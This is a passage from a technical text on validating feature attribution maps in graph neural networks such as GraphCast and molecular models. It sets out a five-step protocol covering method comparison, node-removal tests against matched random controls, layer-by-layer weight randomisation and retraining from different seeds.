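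Such tests appear to be uncommon for graph attributions. The three graph comparisons described above changed inputs or compared molecules, but none scrambled a trained network's weights. The nearest equivalent for GraphCast is the autoencoder trained on a model with random weights, but that test compared activation maps rather than attributions.

For an internal feature, randomisation should start at the feature's own layer and work back towards the input. Scrambling later layers can't change $f_k(v)$ or its map, so it doesn't test the map. The feature's direction $w_k$ stays fixed. It no longer represents a cyclone or a nitro group in the scrambled network, but it still gives a value of $f_k(v)$ to explain.

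### A protocol for one feature map

These tests can be combined to check a single map. The order below is a suggestion, not an established standard.

1. Fix the target before looking at any map. This means choosing the feature, the node $v$, the graph and the baseline, and deciding whether the question is about sensitivity or contribution. For a latent of a TopK autoencoder, the target should be the encoder score.

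2. Compute the map with at least two methods that answer the same question, such as gradient × input and integrated gradients. If the network uses attention, add attention times message. Compare each result with the random-walk distribution from $v$. Agreement between methods is weak evidence, since related methods share faults, but a disagreement identifies nodes to test directly.

3. Remove the top nodes in groups of several sizes and measure the change in $f_k(v)$, then keep only those nodes and measure what remains. Compare both results with random groups that match the top nodes in number, distance from $v$, number of neighbours and type of input. With 99 such groups, a top group that is no better than the controls would still cause the largest drop about once in a hundred tries. Repeat the test with replaced inputs instead of deleted nodes. In GraphCast, where the mesh is fixed, replacement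 with values from a storm-free day in the same season is the only sensible choice.

4. Scramble the weights layer by layer, from the feature's layer to the input, and recompute the map each time. Use several random draws and keep the signs of the scores, because absolute values can make unrelated maps look alike. If the map barely changes, check it against the random-walk distribution and the size of the inputs before blaming the method.

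5. Train the network again from different random starts and repeat the first three steps. The leakage of integrated gradients for permeability averaged 0.26 over three runs, with a standard deviation of 0.16, so one run could have given a very different impression. A neuron's number means nothing in a new network. One has to find the matching feature by comparing activations on the same graphs, and for a sparse autoencoder one also has to retrain the autoencoder on the original network. If no matching feature appears, the map can still be correct for the original network, but it describes only that network. If the feature returns with a different map, the removal tests can show whether the two networks compute it from different nodes or whether one of the maps is wrong.
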